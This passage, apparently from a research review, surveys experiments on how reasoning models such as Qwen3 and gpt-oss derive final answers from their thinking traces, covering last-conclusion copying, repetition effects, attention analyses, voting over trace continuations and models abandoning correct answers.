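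| Trace supplied | Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 48.0% | 53.1% | 29.9% | 35.9% |
| Final line only | 46.0% | 52.2% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| All but the final line | 42.1% | 50.2% | 21.4% | 32.2% |
| None | 41.8% | 43.7% | 18.2% | 25.6% |
| Trace from another question | 7.2% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

With only the final line of the trace, the score stays within 2.0 points of the full-trace score, and removing that line lowers the score by 2.9 to 8.5 points. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, the other lines give almost no benefit without it. Qwen3-14B, however, keeps about two thirds of the trace's benefit without the final line, perhaps because an earlier step already names the answer or leaves only a small inference to make.

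The bottom row is the clearest sign of copying. These models had the right documents in their input and answered 18–44% of the questions without a trace, but fewer than 9% when given a trace about a different question. If they had treated the trace as optional help, they would have ignored it and used the documents.

Changing the answer inside an otherwise relevant trace also often makes the reply wrong. The researchers took questions that four sizes of Qwen3 had answered correctly and replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. This made 39.9–63.6% of the replies wrong, and in 27.5–41.8% of cases the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Deleting the step most similar to a supporting sentence made only 5.4–16.3% of replies wrong. The models therefore depended more on the stated answer than on the premise behind it. But the edit replaced the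 answer wherever it appeared in the trace, so the result is stronger evidence that the models copy a stated answer than that they prefer the last one.

These traces were also much shorter than the ones reasoning models write for hard mathematics. In the conflict experiment on HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B's traces averaged 68 tokens. The final line is a large part of a trace that short, and there is little room before it for several conflicting conclusions.

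### Asking for a check and reasoning again

Telling Qwen3-14B to check the reasoning did not reduce how often it repeated an outdated conclusion on HotpotQA. Li and colleagues tested this under continuation by telling the model that the reasoning might be outdated, and that it should check each step against the evidence and answer from the evidence if the two disagreed. The model repeated the outdated conclusion in 73.6% of conflicts with this instruction and 72.2% without it.

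The model had little opportunity to obey because its thinking block was already closed and it wrote only about nine tokens after the trace. Any check would have had to happen inside the computation that produced those tokens.

The other remedy was to let the model reason again. It received the current evidence and the old trace, presented as earlier notes that might be wrong, and wrote a new trace before answering. It then followed the evidence in 86.6% of the HotpotQA conflicts and the old conclusion in 4.4%. It had been 90.2% accurate when it first reasoned from the same evidence, so the old notes did little harm. Reasoning again roughly doubled the amount of generated text. On MuSiQue, the model followed the evidence in 80.8% of conflicts after reasoning again.

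The last-conclusion rule predicts this result, because the new trace ends on a new conclusion and the reply repeats it. The result also fits a model that selects the better-supported answer, since the new conclusion rests on the current evidence. The model needed space to write a new conclusion, and an instruction to distrust the old one was not enough.

A related test with gpt-oss-20b also supports this. The model wrote traces from irrelevant paragraphs, and these led to wrong answers on 1,578 HotpotQA questions both under continuation and in a separate call. When the researchers kept the bad trace and supplied the right paragraphs beside it, the model answered 4.1% of these questions correctly under continuation and 32.4% in a separate call. When it answered from a trace written from the right paragraphs, the figures were 49.8% and 49.7%, so the arrangement made almost no difference once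 the trace had a better conclusion.

### Which parts of the trace the reply attends to

Attention weights give some indication of which parts of a trace the model uses for its reply. Each layer of these models has several attention heads. For every new token, a head assigns weights to all the tokens before it, and these weights add up to 1. The higher a token's weight, the more of its information the head passes on.

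Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, measured attention weights in three small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they used 100 responses to competition mathematics problems and 100 to everyday requests. Averaged over all layers and heads, the reply's tokens attended substantially to the trace and relatively little to the question. The heads that attended most to the trace were mainly in the middle layers.

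When writing the reply, the model gave almost no attention weight to the end-of-thinking token. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the token mainly marks where the trace stops. The low weights are evidence against the idea that the model summarizes its conclusion in that token and then reads it back.

Attention in the other direction, from the end-of-thinking token back to the trace, is more selective. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, found that in a model from the same family it often fell on passages that open the reasoning or sum up its main conclusions. They used this to prune traces as the model wrote them. Every 200 tokens, they inserted a request to stop and summarise, followed by the end-of-thinking token, and recorded how much attention that token gave to each part of the trace. They then deleted the tokens that received the least attention, starting with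 the least-attended steps, from the model's stored context. Finally, they removed the request and let the reasoning resume.

Pruning raised average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems from 57.9% to 63.4% for one model and from 52.6% to 55.9% for another. The deleted passages were evidently unnecessary, and some may have been distracting. But the pruning took place during the reasoning, so the gain could come from better reasoning afterwards and doesn't show that the model chose more accurately among its conclusions when writing the reply.

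While the model writes the reply, its attention also moves through the trace. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, tracked this in three models on school arithmetic problems. For each token of the reply, they calculated the average position of its attention within the trace:

y = Σ tⱼ pⱼ

Here tⱼ is the position of trace token j, on a scale where the trace ends at 1, and pⱼ is the share of the reply token's attention to the trace that falls on token j. If 30% of this attention is at position 0.2 and 70% is at 0.9, then y = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69.

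In correct solutions, attention usually moved steadily from early to later parts of the trace as the reply progressed, with repeated returns to the problem's conditions, the plan and the conclusions. *ATTNPO* (2026) starts from a similar idea, that some attention heads attend to the essential steps during the answer stage and ignore redundant ones.

This forward movement fits the last-conclusion rule, since a reply normally states its result near its end, when attention has reached the later part of the trace. A simpler explanation is that the reply to a mathematics problem usually retells the solution in order, so the model would be expected to attend to the steps in order. An average position can also hide a conflict. In the remainder example, a token that split its attention equally between a 7 at position 0.6 and a 27 at position 1.0 would have an average of 0.8, where neither number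 appears.

Some individual attention maps suggest that the model used earlier solutions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues plotted the attention of single heads on a few problems and saw the same forward path. It often stopped near a "wait" or "alternatively", words that tend to follow a complete solution, so the reply may have been restating the solution from before the recheck. Other maps had several parallel paths, as if the model were drawing on two solutions at once. These maps can't show which of several conflicting conclusions becomes the final answer, because there are so few examples and no sign that the solutions disagreed.

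Chen and colleagues also asked whether orderly attention goes with correct answers. Three people judged the attention maps of 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions from one model. They found the orderly pattern in 48 of the correct solutions and 4 of the incorrect ones. Scattered attention may not cause the wrong answers, because a confused trace may produce both. The researchers then shifted the model's activations towards those typical of orderly, correct solutions and away from those of disorderly, incorrect ones. Accuracy rose by up to 2.6%. The two groups differed in correctness as well as attention, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention either.

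### Why attention doesn't prove influence

*Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which sentences matter in a trace, cautions that attention weights don't necessarily show causal links. A weight determines how much of a token's information one head passes on, but later layers may not use that information. A token can also influence the reply indirectly. For example, the model may have used the earlier 7 when it wrote 27, so the reply could depend on the 7 even if it attends only to the 27.

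Xue and colleagues measured attention and influence separately in their letter-counting task. They estimated the influence of each position by fitting the model's final preference to the sequence of letters:

preference = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T

Here xᵢ is +1 if letter i is one target, −1 if it is the other, and 0 if it is neither. The weight wᵢ is the influence of position i, b is a constant and T is the number of letters. A model that counts correctly gives every position the same weight.

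When the models reasoned before answering, the weights became nearly equal. But they still attended mostly to the first and last of the original letters when they answered, although the middle letters had as much influence. In the traces that the researchers examined, the models had recounted the letters, and they attended partly to the written counts and conclusions when answering. The middle letters apparently influenced the answer through that text. This supports the view that models read their answers off results they have already written, but measuring only attention to the original letters would have given the wrong idea of which ones mattered.

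Attention to a trace can also depend more on its position than on its content. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared attention to real traces with attention to the same traces with their sentences shuffled. On school arithmetic, their measure was 23% for both real and shuffled traces in the very small Qwen3-0.6B, but 9% for real traces and 3% for shuffled ones in a DeepSeek-R1 model.

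Changing the model's activations directly is a stronger test. Zhang, Lin and colleagues did this to key reasoning tokens in a controlled setting and found that it could flip the answer, so information does flow from the trace to the reply. This doesn't show whether a later conclusion affects the reply more than an earlier one, which can only be tested on a trace with at least two conclusions.

### Moving a conclusion without changing it

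Li and colleagues ran experiments in which a trace conflicts with outside evidence or its only conclusion is edited. They didn't test conflicting conclusions within the same trace. The closest thing to a test of order is an experiment by Garcia, who changed the position of a wrong answer without changing the working.

Garcia gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 school arithmetic problems with correct worked steps and a wrong stated answer. When the wrong answer was the last step, the model repeated it on 59% of the problems and gave the right answer on 41%. When the same wrong answer appeared in a header marked "Context:" before the question, the model repeated it on 2% and was right on 94%.

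The effect is large, but the move changed more than the order. A number in a header before the question isn't a conclusion of the trace, and nothing in particular would lead the model to treat it as an answer. So the experiment didn't swap two equally well-supported answers.

The closing line was also labelled as the answer, with words such as "The answer is". Garcia offers three explanations for its effect. The model may have learned from instruction training to treat such a line as authoritative, may be completing a familiar format, or may give more weight to recent answers. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model without instruction training repeated the wrong closing answer on 90% of problems, so instruction training can't be the whole cause. The experiment doesn't separate the other two explanations.

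Nor does the closing line make the rest of the trace irrelevant. In a further test, Garcia combined correct or corrupted steps with a correct or wrong closing answer:

| Steps | Closing answer | Qwen3-8B correct | Qwen3-8B repeats the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | – |
| Corrupted | Correct | 98.7% | – |
| Correct | Wrong | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 4.7% | 92.0% |

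When a trace ended with a correct answer, the model's final answer was correct almost as often after bad steps as after good ones. When the trace ended with a wrong answer, the model still answered correctly only about a third of the time after good steps, and far less often after bad ones. The steps would have made no difference if the model always adopted the last conclusion.

Some larger models resisted much better. The wrong closing answer prevailed on 48% of problems for Qwen3-14B, 30% for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, and 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. Most of the worked solutions came from the dataset, not from the models. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote its own, however, it followed a wrong closing answer 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the supplied ones. (Altered digits at the end of a calculation are a related attack, which a later section covers.)

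Basu and Chakraborty changed the order more thoroughly by shuffling all the sentences of many leading models' traces. On school arithmetic, this rarely changed the answer for most of the models (2.5% of the time for GPT-5.4, 2.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.4% for gpt-oss-120b). The exceptions included OpenAI's o4-mini, whose answer changed 84% of the time, but deleting a single sentence changed it about as often, so order may not have been the problem. For the models whose answers rarely changed, a conclusion apparently didn't need to come last when no other conclusion conflicted with it, but the test can't show what happens when conclusions conflict.

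In other experiments, early text seems to influence the answer more than late text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that errors planted early in a trace carried through to the answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% for errors in the middle and 22.5% for late ones. Liao and colleagues likewise reported that the first step had an outsized effect. But early errors have more steps after them in which to spread, and task difficulty also varied with position. Among cases with only three or four steps left, the rates no longer declined steadily (29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%).

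Even if replies always copy the last conclusion, an early mistake can affect the final answer, because the model may continue from the mistake and reach a different last conclusion. In the experiments of Garcia and Li and colleagues, the trace was already complete, so its early lines could no longer change its ending.

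## Does the most repeated conclusion win?

A model might tend to give whichever answer its trace states most often. Whether it does is a separate question from whether picking the most frequent answer would make a system more accurate. Experiments on picking the most frequent answer have had some success, but they count new answers that the model generates on request, not those already in its trace. There is much less evidence on whether repeating a conclusion inside a trace makes the model choose it.

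### Voting over continuations of one trace

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, had each model write one complete trace per problem. They split the trace at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". They then gave the model the problem and the first piece of the trace, and let it carry on reasoning from there to an answer. They did the same with the first two pieces, the first three and so on, up to the whole trace. A trace with n pieces therefore produced n new answers, A₁ to Aₙ, and the method returns the most frequent of them, the mode:

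A_mode = the answer a with the largest Σⱼ 1[Aⱼ = a]

The term 1[Aⱼ = a] is 1 if continuation j ended on a, and 0 otherwise. If two answers tie, the one that appeared earlier in the sequence wins. Hammoud and colleagues also measured how much the answers disagreed, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the n answers equal to a. The entropy is 0 when every continuation gives the same answer, and it rises as the answers spread out.

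Suppose the remainder trace is split after each of its five candidates, and the continuations end on 7, 12, 7, 7 and 27. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is about 1.37 bits, and voting over the continuations selects the mode, 7. Counting mentions would instead select 12, which appears twice in the trace, while 7 appears only once.

Hammoud and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The most common answer was more accurate than the answer at the end of the original trace by up to 13.3 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 10 points on AIME 2025. In a few cases it was less accurate, by up to 6.7 points.

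Each of these tests has only 30 problems, so the two largest gains are four problems and three, and the largest loss is two. These are the extremes of 28 comparisons, because each model continued its traces on each test both by always taking the most probable token and by sampling at random. A loss of two problems requires at least two cases in which the last answer was right and the mode wrong, but Hammoud and colleagues write that they saw none.

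On average, continuations disagreed less, as measured by entropy, on problems the model had solved than on problems it had got wrong. Disagreement could therefore serve as a warning that an answer is unreliable.

The token limit makes the accuracy gains harder to interpret. The models could generate at most 8,192 new tokens per call, and Qwen3-8B, in the study by Kang and colleagues, averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME 2025 before it wrote its first candidate. Hammoud and colleagues used other models, but some of their original traces probably ran out of room before reaching an answer. Each continuation came with a fresh allowance, so it could finish work that the original had to abandon. This would raise accuracy even if voting contributed nothing. It might also explain why continuations that always took the most probable token gave new answers at all instead of reproducing the original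 ending. (Small differences in how the prompt was laid out could have had the same effect.)

The votes are also correlated, because each continuation starts from part of the same trace, and the model tends to keep an answer once that part states one. An answer that the model reaches early and keeps for most of the trace will therefore get votes from most of the cuts. The method should help most when a trace goes wrong near its end. In one example, most continuations gave the correct answer, 96, while the original trace ended on 50.

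A single continuation from each point is a noisy guide to what the model would usually answer there. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) instead uses repeated continuations from the same point, and rates the point as high only when it is statistically clear that more than half of them reach the correct answer.

### Spending the same tokens on fresh attempts

Completing a trace from dozens of different points takes far more tokens than writing it once. A system could instead use those tokens to solve the problem several times from scratch and return the most common answer, which is ordinary majority voting. Hammoud and colleagues compared their method only with the trace's last answer.

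In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison between voting over continuations of one trace and majority voting over fresh attempts. They tested five newer models, including gpt-oss-120b and Mistral's Ministral3-14B. With the same number of tokens, voting over continuations did not consistently beat majority voting. It may still beat a single answer on these models, but there is no clear reason to use extra tokens for it rather than for fresh attempts.

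Iwase and colleagues' own method, prefix consistency, starts by having the model write many independent traces. It then cuts each trace after 75% of its tokens, has the model write a new ending, and checks whether that ending reaches the same answer as the original. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answers matched, on competition mathematics and on a harder set of science problems.

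| Model | AIME 2025, correct answers | AIME 2025, wrong answers | FrontierScience-Olympiad, correct answers | FrontierScience-Olympiad, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 61.7% | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.8% | 42.6% | 55.4% | 14.0% |
| Nemotron3-30B | 74.7% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 24.7% |
| Nemotron2-9B | 69.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Ministral3-14B | 77.3% | 26.1% | 56.4% | 26.0% |

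Correct answers came back more often than incorrect ones for every model, here and on two further sets of mathematics problems. When counting votes, the system therefore gives more weight to an answer that appears in both the original and the new ending than to an answer that appears in only one of them. In the strongest version, it gives eight times as much weight.

This weighting can rescue a correct answer that is in the minority. Let r_C be the rate at which correct answers come back and r_W the rate for wrong ones. If a problem has only two possible answers, ordinary voting over many traces settles on the correct one when a single attempt finds it more than half the time. Weighted voting needs only:

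chance of a correct attempt > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With gpt-oss-120b's rates on the science problems, this threshold is 22.3 / (66.0 + 22.3), or about 25%. This figure is only illustrative, because real problems have many possible wrong answers and the rates are averages over problems. The method matched the accuracy of large-scale majority voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. It gave little or no benefit where single attempts were already nearly as good as voting, as with Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025 (90.2% for single attempts, 96.7% for voting).

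If models simply repeated what they had written, wrong answers should come back about as reliably as right ones, so the difference in return rates seems to be evidence against that idea. But the cut may often fall before the trace has stated any answer. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B gave its first candidate answer about 77% of the way through its reasoning on average, by Kang and colleagues' token counts. If these models behave similarly, many of the new endings started from text with no answer to repeat.

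### Why counting mentions is misleading

Counting how often each candidate appears in natural traces can't show whether repetition affects the final answer. Kang and colleagues found that most reflections confirm an answer the model already has, and each confirmation adds to that answer's count.

Much of this repetition comes late. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds that, in five models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model's trial answer first matched its final one. Mentions after that point can't explain how the model first arrived at the answer, although they might help it keep that answer.

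Counting how often a trace mentions each value also includes mentions that reject the value, and loops distort the count further. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows a trace stuck in a loop of affirming its earlier content, and reports that such repeats at the end of an output significantly affected the paper's statistics.

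Leaving rejected mentions out of the count wouldn't fully solve the problem, because writing a value down may still make it more likely to become the final answer, even if it is rejected. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that call software tools. When the input included a failed call, that call became more likely relative to the correct one. In one comparison, the correct call's lead in log-probability shrank by 13.12 nats (natural-log units). These agents copied whole calls, and some used models with under half a billion parameters, so the effect may be much weaker when a large model rejects a number in its own working.

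*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that when models reasoning about images gave a wrong answer, they tended to be more confident in it if their traces had mentioned it more often. Repetition may have raised their confidence, or they may have repeated the answer because they were already confident.

In the same work, one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoned and answered several times in a single conversation, with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in the input. After one round, it gave its answer with nearly complete certainty. If stating an answer once, with reasoning behind it, can have this much effect, repeating it can add little more.

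### Changing the number of copies

Four experiments come closer to isolating the effect of repetition because the researchers set the number of copies themselves, but none used a model's own thinking block.

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had Hunyuan-7B argue for a wrong option on multiple-choice exam questions that Qwen2.5-7B had already answered correctly. Qwen2.5-7B then read the argument and replied with a single letter. It switched to the wrong option 46.3% of the time when the argument came without Hunyuan-7B's reasoning, and 65.8% of the time when the reasoning was included. Replacing the reasoning with an equal length of repeated conclusion sentences raised the rate to 70.9%.

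That is weaker evidence for repetition than it looks, because meaningless padding of the same length achieved 62.3%. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues therefore fixed the total length at 362 tokens, varied the number of copies from one to ten, and filled the rest with padding. The table gives the percentage of questions on which Qwen2.5-7B adopted the wrong option.

| Place of the conclusion sentence | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies |
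|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.4% | 74.3% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Middle | 73.8% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 72.6% |
| End | 73.2% | 73.4% | 73.2% | 72.6% |

A single copy added about 11 points to the effect of padding, and nine more copies added essentially nothing. Zhao and colleagues name repetition as a cause of persuasion, but these figures suggest that the effect came from stating the conclusion clearly once. Their message also contained an argument for the wrong option outside the reasoning, so even the one-copy version stated that option more than once. Most importantly, the message contained no argument for any rival answer, so the experiment tested it against Qwen2.5-7B's own knowledge, not against another conclusion in the text.

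Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, found a similar pattern in translation. They gave nine models a rule that assigned a new English meaning to a familiar Mandarin noun, for example that the word for "programmer" means "apple", and asked them to translate a sentence containing the noun. The models used the new meaning 75.1% of the time with one copy of the rule between the task and the sentence, 75.5% with two copies there, 73.2% with three and 71.7% with five.

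Placement had a larger effect. When Wu and colleagues put one copy before the task and one after the sentence, the models used the new meaning 86.6% of the time. The rate was 84.2% with one copy in the middle and one after the sentence, and 85.2% with copies in all three places. The copy after the sentence probably accounts for most of the increase, since it was closest to the translation. This fits the evidence that a conclusion near the end of a trace has extra influence.

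The models didn't reason before translating in these tests. In a separate test with a single copy, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's use of the new meaning from 56.7% to 98.6% and lowered GPT-5.5's from 84.3% to 79.8%. The change for Qwen3-8B was far larger than any from repetition, so results from models that answer immediately may not hold for models that reason first.

Extra copies can even reduce a word's influence. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a single noun up to 30 times and measured the model's probability for that noun afterwards. Immediately after the repeated block, the probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off. When a new sentence began between the block and the point of measurement, the probability rose at first and then usually fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked at 0.223 with three copies and was 0.065 with 30.

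Wang reports a decline in all 13 models, but measures it from each word's highest point to its value at 30 copies, so the result can't be negative. The average curves are better evidence, and 12 of the 13 peaked before 30 copies. The later position is also more relevant, because a reply starts some distance after the candidates in a trace. But a block of identical nouns contains no question, no reasoning and no grounds for preferring one answer, and real traces usually have hundreds of words between mentions of a candidate.

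Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did place rival conclusions in the same text. They showed 13 models tables of facts about fictional people, places and organisations. Two tables differed on one fact, such as a person's nationality, and they measured the probability of each version in a multiple-choice question. When each version appeared once, models generally favoured a government source over a social media user. When the user's table appeared twice, all 13 favoured the user's version, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points.

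Schuster and colleagues also tested whether the number of sources mattered by attributing the less trusted version to two users but printing the table only once. The shift was only about 6 points, and the models still chose the government's version. Repeating the text mattered much more than adding a source. Telling models that simple repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases did not restore their original preference.

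This result seems to contradict the other experiments, but the facts were fictional and both versions were plausible. The models had little else to base an answer on, so a second copy could decide it. In the studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, the repeated statement conflicted with information the model already had. Repetition might therefore matter most when nothing else distinguishes the candidates. In a mathematics trace, a successful check or the model's own ability to solve the problem would often distinguish them. The models in Schuster and colleagues' study also answered without reasoning, so they could not compare the two versions in writing.

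### What an experiment on a thinking block would need

No published study appears to have inserted n copies of one conclusion and m copies of a rival into a thinking block and measured the reply. Schuster and colleagues' comparison of two tables against one has the closest design.

These experiments used text the model hadn't written, but that may be a minor obstacle to applying them to traces. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), models often abandoned correct answers after reading bad advice. Showing a model its own earlier reasoning and answer reduced the effect of brief bad advice by 22.3 percentage points, and most of this reduction did not depend on presenting the text as the model's own. The text's position could matter more, since Li and colleagues found that models overruled a trace much less often when it was in the thinking block than in the user's message.

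To test this directly, experimenters could take the remainder trace and repeat the unsupported 11 several times near the start, leaving the checks on 7 in place and 27 as the last candidate. In a control version, they would replace the extra copies with neutral text of the same length, because Zhao and colleagues showed that length alone can change an answer. If the model gave 11 as its answer more often with the copies than with the neutral text, repetition would be the likely cause. Adding the copies at the end of the trace would not isolate the effect of repetition, because 11 would then also be the last conclusion.

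## Does the best-checked conclusion win?

In the remainder example, 7 is the only number the model checks in the trace, so the best-checked rule predicts that it will answer 7. Reasoning models don't reliably follow that rule. They sometimes reach a correct answer, confirm it more than once, and still end with a different answer or none.

No published experiment appears to have put a checked and an unchecked candidate in one thinking block and then switched which one was checked. Most of the evidence is about whether models keep correct answers. Correctness is an imperfect substitute for being checked, because a model may guess a correct answer without checking it, and a flawed check can favour a wrong answer.

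### What counts as a real check

A check is real if its result could have counted against the candidate. A model can substitute the candidate back into the problem, solve the problem again by another method, or run code that tests it. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) lists the mistakes that several checks typically catch. Substitution catches a value that solves an intermediate equation but doesn't answer the question. Rebuilding the equation catches a missing operation or a wrong multiplier, and going through the stated conditions catches a forgotten tax or coupon. A real check can still be too weak, as in the example, where 27 would also pass the two divisions.

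A trace can claim to check an answer without testing it, as in "Let me double-check. Yes, it's 12." Lee, Agarwal and colleagues note that most rechecks of a whole solution just restate its answer, whether it is right or wrong. Words such as "wait" are therefore a poor measure of how well a trace has tested a candidate. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) suggests that training can help. After models learned to judge their own solutions, they seemed to check more often when there was an error to find, and to do less of what the paper calls "fake" verification.

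### How often models abandon correct answers

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every line and forced an answer each time. They call it harmful overthinking when at least one forced answer is correct but the final answer is wrong, as in the trajectory 12, 7, 7, 27 if the correct answer is 7. If the final answer is still correct, they call the extra reasoning verbose.

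Most of their tests used models that reason about images. The rate of harmful overthinking ranged from 3.9% of questions for one model on a set of science diagrams to 23.3% for another on visual mathematics. They also tested two models on text-only questions:

| Model and test | Correct with no reasoning | Correct at the end | Correct at some cut | Correct, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
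| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The fourth column shows the accuracy of a system that always stopped at the first correct answer. No real system could do this, because it would need the correct answer in advance. The column also includes correct answers reached by chance. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen3's traces on them averaged 125 lines, so a model that kept switching between options would probably reach the right one at some point.

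Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the explanation. On the image questions, harmful overthinking was more common when the model had to write its own answer (24%) than when it chose from a list (11%), even though it is easier to guess correctly from a list. But the two groups contain different questions, which may differ in difficulty. The AIME figures are harder to attribute to luck because an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but that test has only 30 problems.

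A LessWrong post, *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, reports a similar experiment with Google's Gemma 4 12B on 1,198 multiple-choice questions. The model lost a correct answer on 14.9% of them (12.2% on MMLU-Pro and 28.8% on GPQA). The author suspects that some of these traces showed "fragile correctness", where the model favours the right answer but further reasoning can change it.

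When the author reran the questions where the model had lost the correct answer, the model lost it again on 46.8% of them, far more often than on comparison questions. Losses are therefore concentrated on certain questions, but those may be the hard ones, where the model guesses more. In about a quarter of the original cases, the rerun lost a correct answer to which the model had given a probability above 0.9. The author treats these cases as less likely to be guesses, but models can be very confident in wrong answers, so a high probability doesn't rule out a guess.

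These experiments all rely on forced answers, which the trace may never have stated. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, use a stricter measure called answer drift, which requires that the trace explicitly state the correct answer, for example in a box, and that its last stated answer be wrong. They observe that models prone to drift often derive and seemingly confirm the correct answer several times before abandoning it.

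Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, used GPT-5 to sort the errors a small distilled DeepSeek-R1 model made on 500 mathematics problems into four classes: overthinking, where the trace reaches the correct solution but the model doesn't commit to it; early logical errors; arithmetic errors; and everything else, such as bad formatting. They also tested quantized versions of the model, which store its numbers at lower precision to save memory.

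| Version | Total errors | Errors after reaching the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 72 | 19 (26%) |
| 3-bit, AWQ method | 265 | 139 (52%) |

At full precision, the model abandoned a correct solution on 3.8% of all problems. This is far below the rates that Caldarella and colleagues found, partly because the problems were easier and partly because a correct solution had to appear in the trace. The harshest quantization raised the rate to 27.8% and made the average trace 4.5 times as long.

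A model can abandon an answer without choosing another. In some traces, the quantized models kept starting new lines of reasoning and never produced a reply. Lee, Dai and colleagues describe two traces in which the model found the correct answer, moved away from it and then ran out of tokens. Such traces show that the model failed to stop, but not that it preferred a worse-supported conclusion.

### What makes a model change its mind

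Hesitation words seem to cause some of the losses. Lotfi and colleagues ran the full-precision and quantized models on the same text and compared their probabilities for each next token. The probabilities differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols. They also differed most where the full-precision model was uncertain. Small quantization errors could therefore lead the model to reopen a finished solution.

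To test this, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the score of 50 hesitation words by a fixed amount at every step. Traces became 12–23% shorter on average, accuracy mostly held or improved, and overthinking errors fell by up to 58%. Penalising 50 random tokens had no consistent effect. Penalising the tokens on which the two models agreed most made traces longer and less accurate, so the benefit depended on which words the penalty targeted. Some of the benefit may have come from finishing traces that would otherwise have run on.

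For each case of harmful overthinking on the image questions, Caldarella and colleagues compared the full trace with the trace cut at the last point where the forced answer was still correct. A separate model then labelled the main mistake after that point as a visual, logical or calculation error. Misread images and faulty logic accounted for most of the losses, and calculation errors were never the largest group for any model on any test.

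Their examples show two different ways a model can abandon a correct answer. In one, a model correctly counts six bricks, then wrongly states that two are missing on one side and changes its answer to five. Its later arithmetic is consistent. The model may have treated the new answer as better supported than the old one, so this trace is compatible with a model that tends to choose the answer that appears best checked.

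In the other example, the model was asked which population would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It correctly answered krill, then switched to herring, even though herring would increase according to its own explanation. The trace therefore contained a good reason to reject the later answer.

### When reconsidering helps

Later reasoning also repairs wrong answers. In the experiment by Caldarella and colleagues, Qwen3's GPQA accuracy rose from 37.0% to 55.8%, even though the model lost a correct answer on 22.1% of questions. Models seldom correct a stated answer, but they do correct intermediate steps. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues find that the new version of a step is significantly more likely than the original to feed into the correct final answer. This is the closest natural evidence that models use the results of their checks. However, it concerns steps, and the corrected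 steps were also more often right, which alone could explain the difference.

The timing of revisions differs between successful and unsuccessful traces. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B in *The Shape of Overthinking*, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with thinking turned off, scored every line for backtracking, which means retracting a conclusion, redoing a derivation or abandoning an approach. They grouped backtracks into one burst if each began within 500 words of the one before.

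On the 2024 problems, at moderate score thresholds, 93–96% of correct traces contained a backtrack. The first one typically appeared after about 2,000 words, compared with 3,000 in wrong traces. The difference was larger in the last twentieth of the trace, where backtracks made up 4–5% of lines in correct traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. Correct traces averaged fewer than two bursts with several backtracks, while wrong traces averaged nearly five. Wrong traces also had more bursts in 11 other combinations of model and test.

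Late backtracking may be a symptom of a hard problem rather than the cause of a wrong answer. The wrong traces were more than twice as long as the correct ones, and the main comparison pools easy and hard problems. Early backtracking hardly predicts failure. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built a rule that uses only the backtracking so far to flag traces likely to fail. At 2,000 words, it flagged 21.7% of the 2024 traces. The remaining traces were 73.5% accurate, compared with 73.2% for all traces, so the flagged traces must have been about 72% accurate. At 12,000 words, the same calculation gives 56% for the flagged traces and 79.4% for the rest.

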